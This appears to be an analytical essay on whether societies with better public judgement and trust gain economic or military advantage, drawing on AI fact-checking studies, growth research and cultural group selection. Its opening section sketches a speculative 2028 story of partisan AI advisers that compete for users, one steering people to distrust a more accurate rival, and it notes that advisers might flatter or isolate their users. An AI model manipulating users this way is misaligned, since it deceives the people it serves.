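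People do listen to an AI from the other side of politics if they use it. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans chatbots that drew on either left-wing or right-wing news sources. Both kinds lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones, and a mismatch between the user's politics and the chatbot's mattered only for some true headlines. But the chatbots also changed people's minds when the chatbots were wrong, so the choice of chatbot matters more than how stubborn its users are.

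In a speculative story set in 2028, that choice leads to permanent division. Conservatives, left-wingers and centrists each use an AI adviser that shares their outlook. One system is more accurate than the rest, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a rival becomes very good at making users distrust it. The advisers compete for people who have not yet chosen, until nearly everyone with money or power is permanently attached to one of them.

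The story depends on people never hearing a convincing correction. The experiments suggest that corrections work well on people who receive them, but an adviser built to keep its users could steer them away from competing sources. The story also depends on hardly anyone switching advisers. That is doubtful for questions about money or health, where people eventually notice bad advice, and more plausible for politics, where a voter may never find out that her adviser was wrong.

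Finnveden suggests acting before people take sides, because they may welcome a truthful adviser while they expect it to prove them right and oppose it once they know it will not. He would like laws against paying companies to make their AI favour the payer, and independent organisations that publish how often each AI system says false or contradictory things. He also warns that a law against AI falsehoods could become a political weapon. Countries with trusted courts and independent researchers could adopt such rules more safely than others.

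The software spreads easily. X has released its AI note writer for anyone to copy, and poor countries can use the same leading chatbots as rich ones. But the benefit depends on how many people use these tools. Suppose the same chatbot is available in two countries and lowers belief in a false story by 12 points among the believers who consult it. If 60% of believers consult it in one country and 10% in the other, average belief among all believers falls by 7.2 points in the first and 1.2 in the second.

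Much of the advantage would therefore depend less on schools and more on governments, companies and the institutions that supply and test what chatbots say. China's licensed models already show how far a government can shape the answers. This gap could open or close much faster than one based on education, because a government can block a chatbot, or a company can change its instructions, in a day, while lessons for teenagers would take decades to reach half of a country's adults.

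## Whether better-informed countries become richer, healthier or stronger

Any gap that chatbots leave between countries in how well people judge claims affects competition only if accurate beliefs make a country richer, healthier or stronger. There seems to be no direct test of this, which would require measuring discernment in many countries and then following their incomes, death rates and wars for decades. The OECD's test of 21 countries is only two years old. Researchers have instead compared countries by how democratic they are and how much their people trust one another, which overlap with epistemic resilience but don't measure it directly.

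### Trust and the pandemic

COVID-19 hit nearly every country at about the same time, and official advice worked only if people believed it. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for factors such as altitude, season and income, and death rates for factors such as age, then tested whether 28 other characteristics were associated with better results.

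Expert ratings of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic did not predict their COVID-19 infection rates, but trust did. Infection rates were lower in countries where more people said that most others can be trusted, and in countries where more people trusted the government. If the link is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people.

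Two other results fit poorly with the competitive claim. Neither trust in science nor electoral democracy had a statistically significant link with infections. Of the 28 characteristics, trust in science is probably the closest to believing accurate sources. The test was strict because Bollyky and colleagues checked so many characteristics at once, so it could have missed a modest effect.

They also say their study was not designed to find causes. Some of the trust surveys date from the pandemic itself, so a government that handled the virus well may have earned trust by doing so. Distrustful countries also tend to be corrupt and unequal, which could spread disease regardless of trust. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids the timing problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018. It also links higher trust to fewer deaths, although income inequality may explain part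 of the pattern.

Early in the pandemic, autocracies seemed to be doing better than democracies. Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, estimated that democracy caused more COVID-19 deaths in 2020, but warned that false reporting might have affected the result. According to Tudor (2025), in *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do*, China had reported 8.5 deaths per 100,000 people by June 2023, while a mid-range independent estimate was 185. Taiwan's rate was 184, South Korea's 190 and Japan's 60. On these figures, Taiwan's admired handling of rumours did not give it a clearly lower death rate than China's, though Taiwan avoided China's long lockdowns.

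### What vaccine refusal cost

Vaccine refusal is the best-measured case of people acting on bad information. The health research group KFF estimated in 2022 that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American Covid deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. That is about 7 in every 10,000 Americans, a large loss for a rich country with plenty of vaccine.

Some people went unvaccinated because they distrusted the government, thought they were at little risk, or never got round to it, not because they believed a falsehood. When researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated the cost of vaccine misinformation in 2021, they assumed that it caused between 5% and 30% of refusals, a wide range because nobody had measured the share. Applying that range to KFF's figure gives roughly 12,000 to 70,000 deaths.

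*Fault Lines* (2023), a report by the Council of Canadian Academies, modelled what would have happened in Canada over nine months of 2021 if people who thought the pandemic was a hoax or an exaggeration had been vaccinated as soon as they were eligible. It estimated about 2,800 fewer deaths and C$300 million in hospital savings. The model attributes all of this group's reluctance to misinformation, though some may have accepted the misinformation because they already didn't want the vaccine.

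Much of the harm may not have come from falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined experiments with data on what Americans saw on Facebook. They estimated that posts raising doubts about vaccines that fact-checkers had not flagged as false reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. The flagged posts were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. One of the most viewed stories was a newspaper's accurate report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. Even readers who rejected every false claim would have needed some sense of how rare such deaths are to interpret it.

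A country can lose many lives to bad information without falling behind its rivals economically. C$300 million is about 0.01 per cent of Canada's annual output, though lost work and prolonged restrictions would add to the cost.

### Trust and growth

When people trust one another, strangers can do business without spending much on lawyers, guards and inspections. In an early study of 29 market economies, Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer (1997) found that a country where 10 percentage points more people trusted others grew about 0.8 percentage points faster a year. That would put one country about 22% ahead of another after 25 years, a very large advantage by the measure used for selection between societies.

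Such comparisons are hard to interpret because trusting countries differ from distrustful ones in many other ways, including their laws, schools and geography. Prosperity may also make people more trusting. One solution is to follow trust and income within each country over time, but comparable surveys of trust go back only to the 1980s.

In *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Algan and Cahuc (2010) got around this problem by studying the trust that Americans inherited from their immigrant ancestors. Children pick up some of their parents' trust in others, so the descendants of immigrants to the United States should be more trusting if their ancestors' country was more trusting when the family left. Algan and Cahuc used an American survey that asks people where their ancestors came from and whether most people can be trusted. They compared Americans of similar age, education, income and religion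 whose families came from different countries, and treated the remaining differences in trust as inherited.

They then used the respondents' birth dates, and how many generations their families had been in America, to estimate inherited trust for 1935 and 2000. Americans of French descent had inherited more trust than those of Swedish descent in 1935, but less in 2000. Because the study compared changes over time across 24 places of origin, permanent features of a country, such as its climate, cancelled out. Italy's modern economy also cannot have shaped the attitudes of families who left long before, which makes it less likely that wealth produced the trust.

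Countries whose inherited trust had risen relative to Sweden's had also grown richer relative to Sweden. Algan and Cahuc estimated how much higher income per person would have been in 2000 if each country had inherited Swedish levels of trust. The estimated gain was 69% for Russia, 17% for Italy, 11% for France and 6% for the United Kingdom. France's 11% is only about 0.16 percentage points of growth a year over the 65 years from 1935. The survey treats Africa as a single origin, and the estimated gain there is 546%, which suggests that the method does not work well for the poorest places.

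*Inherited Trust and Growth* (2012), a critical comment with the same title, accepts the link with growth but points out that most of the 1935 estimates rest on tiny samples. The 2000 wave of the international survey that Algan and Cahuc used to check their method also has many odd results. Wars and dictatorships could have damaged both trust and income. Algan and Cahuc adjust for political institutions, but a rough score for how democratic a country is cannot capture all the effects of war and dictatorship in a country like Poland between 1935 and 2000.

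These findings are also hard to use as evidence about epistemic resilience, because the right answer to whether most people can be trusted depends on where you live. In a country full of swindlers, a good judge of evidence would say no. Bollyky and colleagues found that distrust is correlated with corruption, so some distrustful people are probably well informed. Trust is useful when other people deserve it. Honest neighbours and officials may be what makes a country rich, and teaching people to spot fakes would not make their officials honest.

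### Democracy and growth

Democracy is also a stand-in for resilience, because elections, a free press and opposition parties all help a country notice its mistakes. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers up to 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, with 122 moves to democracy and 71 reversals. Countries often become democratic just after an economic slump, so in a simple comparison the slump can look like a trend, or the recovery like an effect of democracy.

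They dealt with the slump in three ways. The first adjusted for each country's recent economic path, and the second compared new democracies with autocracies that had also been likely to democratize. The third used the fact that democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, so a country may change because of its neighbours rather than its own economy. All three gave similar results. After 25 years, a country that became democratic was about 20% richer per person than it would otherwise have been, or 25% by the regional method. The 20% gain amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, but this advantage mostly ends once the country reaches its new income level.

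Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, used the same data but let the effect differ from country to country, and found an average effect of about 10%. The regional-wave result of Acemoglu and colleagues lost its statistical significance when he dropped as little as 3–7% of the observations, while his own remained significant until he had dropped about a third, so the 10% estimate looks safer.

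Narita and Sudo reached the opposite conclusion for this century. They estimated that a country one standard deviation more democratic than another grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly between 2001 and 2019. To isolate the effect of democracy, they used five historical influences on it, such as how many European colonisers died of disease in a country centuries ago. These influences can also affect growth in other ways. Narita and Sudo accept that none of the five is ideal, but hope that the flaws do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. Their figures also rely on official statistics, which autocracies tend to inflate, though probably not by enough to account for the whole gap.

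Most researchers conclude that democracy raises growth. Tudor counts 15 peer-reviewed global studies from the past decade, of which 13 found that democracy clearly raises growth and two found that it does so under some conditions. *Impact of democracy on economic, human, and societal development* (Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research since 2010 and concluded that democracy also improves health and peace, with mixed or no effects on corruption and education. The Case for Democracy (2025), a series of research briefs, is more cautious, concluding that democracies generally have no built-in economic advantage but grow more steadily.

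Resilience is mainly about avoiding disasters, so the most relevant finding may be that autocracies are over-represented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. Suppose one country grows by 4% every year, while another alternates between growing by 14% and shrinking by 6%. Both average 4%, but after 20 years the steady economy has grown by 119% and the erratic one by only 100%. The difference is about 0.5 points of growth a year, and it comes entirely from steadier growth.

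These studies treat democracy as a whole, but only part of it has to do with knowledge. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2024) came closest to separating that part in *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?* They measured freedom of expression, including access to alternative sources of information, separately from fair elections, courts and other institutions. They found that it was one of the three main drivers of long-run growth, alongside freedom of association and a parliament that can restrain the government.

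That is the best evidence here that a society's ability to argue and correct itself makes it richer, but it isn't strong. The gains took a long time to appear. Averaged over all the years since each country's change, freedom of expression raised income by about 3%, which could be chance. A later paper by the same researchers, *Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025), covers countries that lost democracy between 1999 and 2023. Incomes fell by about 1.5% on average, and by 4–6% after two decades. Most of the loss came from the collapse of fair elections, and losing freedom of expression mattered much less. A country that silences its newspapers may not lose income within the period its government plans for.

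A little openness does not necessarily help either. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) extends the method of Acemoglu and colleagues to hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, and finds that these regimes carry economic costs of their own.

### Winning wars

False beliefs do harm sooner in war than in trade. In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam examined wars since 1816 and found that democracies usually won, especially when they started the war.

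| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when another state attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |
| Mixed | 58% | 40% |

Reiter and Stam's explanation for why democracies win wars is partly about knowledge. An elected leader who loses a war is likely to lose office, so he picks his wars carefully. He also hears more criticism of his plans, from opponents and the press, than a dictator does from officials who are afraid of him. Reiter and Stam also think democracies' soldiers fight with more initiative, but they found less support for the idea that democracies win because they are richer or help one another.

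The 93% comes from about 15 wars, of which democracies lost one. Alexander Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, objected that Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw and had not treated states that joined a war later as a separate group. When he corrected for both, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. With so few cases, adding just three draws to 14 wins and one defeat would lower the success rate from 93% to 78%.

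Downes also used Vietnam to question the idea that voters make leaders careful. In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson sent American troops into a war that he doubted he could win, partly because he feared the political damage of abandoning South Vietnam. Michael Desch, another critic, argued that a country's type of government hardly affects whether it wins wars once you allow for its power and circumstances. Democracies were on the winning side in the Second World War, for example, but the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany.

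The 2003 invasion of Iraq doesn't clearly support either side. The United States defeated the Iraqi army in weeks, so it counts as a democracy that chose a war it could win. But the reason it gave for the war was false, and the occupation went badly for years. An army can be wrong about why it is fighting and still win, as long as it judges the enemy's strength roughly correctly.

Tudor adds that democracies very rarely fight one another, though they are at least as likely as other states to fight autocracies. If democracy is the cause, the peace could benefit them more than winning wars does.

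### The United States, China and Finland

The countries that lead in AI do not lead in judging information. The United States and China have by far the strongest AI industries, but Americans finished in the bottom third of the OECD's test, and China, which censors heavily, did not take part. Finland came first, but its income per person, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in the mid-2020s as in 2008, while income per person in the United States had risen by about a quarter.

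Finland's economy suffered from falling demand for paper, an ageing population and the collapse of trade with Russia, none of which good public judgement could have prevented. Denmark shares most of Finland's advantages, and it grew considerably faster. Finland therefore doesn't show that resilience slows growth, only that any benefit is small enough for a few bad industrial shocks to outweigh.

The biggest shock was the fall of Nokia, which once made more mobile phones than any other company. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016) interviewed its managers and engineers about how it lost the smartphone market. They concluded that middle managers were afraid to tell their superiors how far behind the company's software was, so top managers kept promising more than Nokia could deliver. Officials in autocracies hide bad news from rulers in a similar way, but Nokia was based in one of the world's most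 trusting democracies, whose schools and newspapers could not fix the problem inside the company.

American success has other sources, such as a huge market, plentiful investment, strong universities and the ability to attract talented foreigners, none of which depends on the average American being good at spotting false headlines. Size alone makes the comparison with Finland unfair, since Finland is too small to train the largest AI models, however well informed its people are.

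### Expert institutions and ordinary citizens

The American case suggests that a few institutions with high standards may matter more for wealth than the judgement of the average citizen. A good laboratory can thrive in a country full of conspiracy theories, and a well-informed public can't make up for a laboratory that misjudges its own results. Tudor cites a study in which a one-standard-deviation improvement in academic freedom was associated with 41% more patent applications. Democracy as a whole had no significant link with innovation. China's losses after it blocked Google also fit this pattern, because they fell on inventors and economists rather than on the general public.

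Ordinary citizens matter more in a pandemic or a bank panic. This fits Bollyky and colleagues' finding that infections were more strongly linked to trust between people than to any measure of hospitals or expert preparation. Tudor also cites evidence that a fully free press adds about 1.6 years to life expectancy, probably because reporters expose failures that officials would rather hide. That benefit depends on good journalists and on readers who believe them and vote accordingly.

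The two kinds of judgement may also depend on each other. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy raised incomes more in countries where a larger share of people had been to secondary school. Expert institutions also depend on funding from politicians, whom voters choose. If voters came to believe that their universities were frauds, they could elect politicians who cut the funding within a few years, long before the damage to research showed up in the growth figures.

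### Trust and the adoption of AI

Countries will gain more from using AI than from inventing it, so trust could matter more in the next few decades than it has so far. Edelman, a firm that surveys trust around the world, reported in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. A survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, published the same year, found that people in emerging economies trusted and used AI more than people in rich ones. These surveys cannot show that trust leads to use, because people usually come to trust a tool they have used and found helpful.

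Trust in AI is also different from trust in other people and in institutions, which is high in the Nordic countries. Firms there have been quick to adopt AI. According to Eurostat, 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, as did 38% of Finnish ones and 35% of Swedish ones. The EU average was 20%, and in Bulgaria and Romania it was below 10%. But the Nordic countries are also richer than most of Europe, with more graduates and better digital services, and any of these could explain the gap in adoption.

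If trust helps, one reason may be that workers who trust their employers and the state worry less about losing their jobs to a new system or having their data misused. A trusted government can also introduce AI in tax offices and hospitals with less resistance. But fast adoption is valuable only if people use AI for the right things, and Eurostat counts a firm as having adopted AI even if it puts an unreliable chatbot in charge of its customers' accounts.

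## Whether selection between societies acts fast enough

Good judgement may make a country slightly richer or safer, but it gives the country a competitive advantage only if these gains add up before rivals copy what it does. In the past, such gains seem to have taken centuries to add up. AI could speed this up, or it could determine which countries lead before good judgement has had time to matter.

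### Three routes

Researchers who study how cultures evolve call the process cultural group selection. A custom that helps a whole group can spread by three routes:

- Replacement: groups with the custom grow, split, and take over the land or people of groups without it.
- Copying: people adopt the customs of groups that are visibly doing better.
- Migration: people leave groups that work badly and join groups that work well.

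All three depend on groups staying different. People tend to do what most of their neighbours do and often punish those who don't, so newcomers usually take up local customs. This keeps groups distinct even when many people move between them.

Honest habits face an extra obstacle because they often put the people who practise them at a disadvantage. An official who truthfully reports bad figures may lose a promotion to one who invents good ones, so the habit tends to die out inside each country. It can still spread if countries with honest officials gain enough. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) used a formula in which a habit spreads if the group's net gain is more than (1 − *F*)/*F* times the individual's loss, where *F* is the share of variation in the habit that comes from differences between groups rather than within them. If *F* is 0.01, the group has to gain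 99 times what the individual loses, but if *F* is 0.5, any gain larger than the loss is enough. In surveys of nations, religions and political groups, *F* was consistently above 0.01 and for some attitudes above 0.6, so the condition is hard to meet for some habits and easy for others.

### How fast clans replaced one another

The best measurements of replacement come from New Guinea. The anthropologist Mervin Meggitt estimated that war killed 35% of men among the Mae Enga, a highland people. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used his data and similar records to estimate how often clans disappeared. Peter Turchin, who studies how large states form, reports on his blog that their rates ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. At the median rate, half of all clans would disappear in about 95 years. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*,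 a review article, gives a lower rate of 10%.

Most members of a defeated clan survived and scattered to other clans, often ones where they had relatives. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain that this kind of defeat cannot do much to spread genes, because the losers carry theirs into the winning groups. It can spread customs, since the refugees tend to adopt those of their hosts.

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that at these rates a custom that helped its group could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose 16.7% of clans without a useful custom disappear each generation, clans with it never do, and all survivors split equally often to refill the land. The custom would go from 10% of clans to half in about 300 years and to 90% in about 600.

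Those assumptions are generous, because a clan could also lose a war through bad luck or a shortage of men. The New Guinea records also contain little information about the winners' customs. Richerson and his co-authors think the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, are a clearer case. The Nuer's rules about marriage payments helped them maintain larger tribes, so they could send more men to a fight. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka land and absorbed many Dinka.

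Turchin adds that clans in New Guinea often died out but cultures rarely did. The island still has more than 1,000 languages, which means that one people rarely replaced another. Most of the fighting was between clans that shared a language and a culture, and mountains and forest kept it local. On the open grasslands of Eurasia, Iranian, Turkic and Mongol speakers spread over thousands of kilometres and displaced whole languages. Competition selects only among the groups that compete. Intense competition between a country's firms and newspapers therefore does little to spread a trait that the whole country shares.

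Countries today are more like New Guinea's language groups than its clans. About half the states that existed in 1816 have disappeared, but Fazal found that conquest has destroyed very few since 1945. Even if all the lost states had disappeared by 1945, the rate of loss would have been about 13% per generation, below the New Guinea median.

### The arithmetic of growing faster

A society can also replace others peacefully by growing faster. Suppose a group of societies produces a share *p* of the world's output. Its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are its output divided by everyone else's. If its output grows faster than everyone else's by *s* per year, its odds are multiplied by e^(*st*) after *t* years, where e is about 2.718.

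A group with 10% of world output has odds of 1 to 9. To reach half of world output, it has to multiply those odds by 9, which takes (ln 9)/*s* years, or about 2.2/*s* (ln is the natural logarithm).

| Growth advantage a year | Where the figure comes from | Years to go from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 points | Algan and Cahuc's estimate for France with Swedish levels of trust | about 1,370 |
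| 0.5 points | Invented example | about 440 |
| 0.8 points | Knack and Keefer's estimate for 10 points more people trusting others | about 275 |
| 2 points | Invented example | about 110 |
| 30 points | Invented example, far beyond any lasting gap between large economies | about 7 |

The empirical estimates in the table are for trust, which is only a rough stand-in for epistemic resilience, and nobody has shown that such an advantage can last for centuries. The growth advantage from democracy, for example, mostly ended once countries were about 20% richer. A group that gained 20% and then grew at the same rate as everyone else would go from 10% of world output to 11.8% and stay there.

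Many of the benefits of good judgement are probably one-off gains of this kind. A country that saves 1% of its output every year by preventing fraud will be 1% richer next year and 1% richer in fifty years, but it won't grow any faster. If every country in the group did this, the group's share would rise from 10% to 10.09%. Jackson's follower has a similar limitation, since it gains on the leader by the same amount each year.

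Avoiding crises gives a country a lasting growth advantage only if those crises do permanent damage. If a banking panic cuts output by 5% and the economy then recovers completely, a country that avoids the panic gets only a temporary lead. If the loss is permanent and such panics happen every 20 years, avoiding them adds about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth. Even with that advantage, a country that starts with 10% of world output would take about 860 years to reach half. Better research could increase growth more, because one discovery often leads to others.

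### Copying and moving

Norms can spread much faster when societies copy each other than when one society replaces another. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Richerson describes a mathematical model in which people imitate others and live in separate but connected groups. In this model, norms that help a group can spread rapidly, and good norms that arose in different groups can combine.

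How fast people copy something depends on whether they can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with the "gangs" of fishers who share lobster grounds. If one gang starts using radios, its neighbours can see the antennas on its boats and may buy radios too. They can't see how well it keeps its books. Good bookkeeping might never spread by imitation, but it could still become common if gangs without it tended to fail.

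The traits that make up epistemic resilience vary in how easily other societies can observe and test them. Any country can see Taiwan's rumour-checking chatbot and build one, but the habits of an honest statistics office are hard to see from outside. Shared norms, such as accepting election results, are also difficult to try out, because fifty volunteers can't test them the way they can test a chatbot.

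The formula for growth also describes copying. If the odds that a country has adopted some practice rise by 20% a year, the practice will spread from 10% of countries to half in about 12 years. But by then the pioneers no longer have much of an advantage. If a practice adds 2 percentage points to a country's annual growth and rivals copy it after ten years, the pioneer ends up about 22% ahead. It would get the same lead from a practice that added half a point but that nobody copied for forty years. In either case, a group of pioneers that started with 10% of world output would end with about 12%.

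Societies can also change without copying anyone. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that groups compete but doubts that this is the main reason cooperative norms spread. In his view, people judge the norms they live under and reshape them in their own interest where they can. The new norms often help the group, especially when it is in conflict with another, because its members then succeed or fail together. If he is right, societies could adapt faster than selection between them would allow. Taiwan passed its Anti-Infiltration Act about a year after the shocks of 2018, without waiting for less resilient countries to fail. In an autocracy, though, those who could redesign the statistics office may benefit from its flattering figures and so prefer to leave it alone.

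Migration changes who does a country's work more than it changes the country's size. If immigration made a group of countries' population grow half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, the group would still need 440 years to go from 10% of the world's people to half. But a few thousand skilled researchers could change a country's position in AI within a few years. In laboratory experiments by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), people readily moved from groups that could not punish cheats to groups that could. Real migrants also tend to leave countries with weak law for countries with stronger law. But higher wages also attract them, so a country can gain talented people without judging information especially well.

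### When growth itself accelerates

All these calculations assume that growth rates stay constant, which AI might change. If machines could do everything that workers do, an economy could use its output to build more machines, which would produce more output, and so on. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what this would mean for competition between countries. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger country grows faster and the ratio increases.

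Davidson models a country's output with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and its growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output. The table applies this equation to two invented countries, a larger one that starts out growing at 3% a year and a smaller one that starts at 2.4%.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
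|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 250 | 154 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 286 | 3.5 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 385 | 26 |

The equation gives infinite output a few months after year 33, which is impossible, so real growth would have to level off. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges.

If growth did accelerate like this, a one-off gain would compound after all. For example, if two countries were identical except that one started with 1% more output, perhaps because it avoided a banking panic, then under the same equation that country would be 11% ahead after 30 years and 33% ahead after 32.

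This is the best argument that a small advantage from good judgement could become a large one in decades. But the same equation magnifies any early lead, whatever caused it. The United States and China are ahead because of their size, chips and AI companies, and that lead would also widen. A well-informed country that started small would fall further behind. It would be much harder for Jackson's runner-up to overtake the winner through lower losses.

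Davidson also considers the objection that countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. In a contest between trading blocs, Finland's good judgement would matter mainly for what it added to its bloc.

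Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Others can buy, steal or reverse-engineer what the leader discovers. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Davidson expects considerable diffusion by default, because AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside any one country. American AI systems would earn money by telling German workers how to make better robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but its own companies would lose income and foreign rivals might take their place.

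He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc led by the United States is the most likely to try this, by extending its existing limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

AI advisers can cross borders as easily as robot designs, so diffusion affects judgement as well as output. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, and the internet reached them about six years after it reached rich countries. But they also found that the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened. Output per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali in 1800 and is now about 25 times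 higher. AI could spread good advice around the world within a few years and still leave large differences in how much people rely on it.

### The years that remain

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting group AI Futures Project expect AI to meet a demanding definition of a superhuman researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. AI meets this definition when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They revised their forecasts because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports similar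 shifts among other forecasters.

Such forecasts change a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

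Even if the new forecast is ten years too early and superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2037, replacement would be too slow. It takes over a century even with a growth advantage of 2 points. Schools would also be too slow, since a course for every 15-year-old that began now would have reached only about a tenth of adults by then. A government that wants better public judgement during the transition has to work mostly with adults, existing institutions, and tools it can introduce quickly.

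A short contest also leaves few chances for selection to favor the more resilient society. Suppose a resilient country has a 5% chance of a crippling information crisis during the critical years and its less resilient rival has a 10% chance, independently of each other. There is an 85.5% chance that neither has a crisis, in which case the difference in resilience has no effect. The rival alone is crippled 9.5% of the time, and the resilient country alone 4.5% of the time. Over fifty such contests the resilient country would very probably come out ahead, but with advanced AI there may be time for only one. Resilience would still be worth having, as insurance is, but its spread would depend heavily on luck.

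### Firms and agencies

Selection works much faster on firms than on societies. A firm can grow 30 percentage points a year faster than its competitors for several years, and at that rate a group of firms with a tenth of a market would have half of it in about seven years. Hard disk drive makers that fell behind the latest technology often went bankrupt. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that much of what makes a firm good is in its unwritten routines and the skills of its staff. Rivals find these hard to copy even when they hire people away, so a better firm often wins by taking over the market. A bank that had learned to resist cloned voices and false rumours could gain customers this way within a few years.

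Competition between firms can reward a whole country for a better way of producing knowledge, as it did in synthetic dyes. British companies were the first to make these dyes, but German companies persuaded their provincial governments to support research chemists in the universities, then hired the chemists' students and built the first industrial research laboratories. Germany came to dominate the world market within a few decades, by 1900. According to the business historian Johann Peter Murmann, Britain and the United States began to copy the German system on a large scale only after the Second World War, about half a century later. Germany's lead was in one industry, though, and it did not save the country from its leaders' disastrous decisions to go to war.

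Competition between firms also rewards whatever customers pay for. It should improve a bank's fraud checks, because the bank loses money when they fail, but it won't necessarily make an AI adviser more truthful if customers like flattery. A multinational firm also takes its methods to every country where it operates, which improves judgement in each and narrows the differences between them. Davidson thinks a single company could plausibly outgrow the world, though this is less likely than a country doing so. If one did, its own judgement might matter more than any public's.

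Government agencies rarely face this kind of pressure. A statistics office usually has no competitor and seldom closes for publishing poor figures. But governments already create competition on purpose elsewhere. Competition law bars firms from colluding, and patents expire so that others can copy an invention. A finance ministry could ask several teams to forecast the same things, then publish their scores and move funding to the most accurate. It might learn which team to trust within a year or two on questions such as next quarter's inflation, but learning which to trust on wars or pandemics would take much longer.
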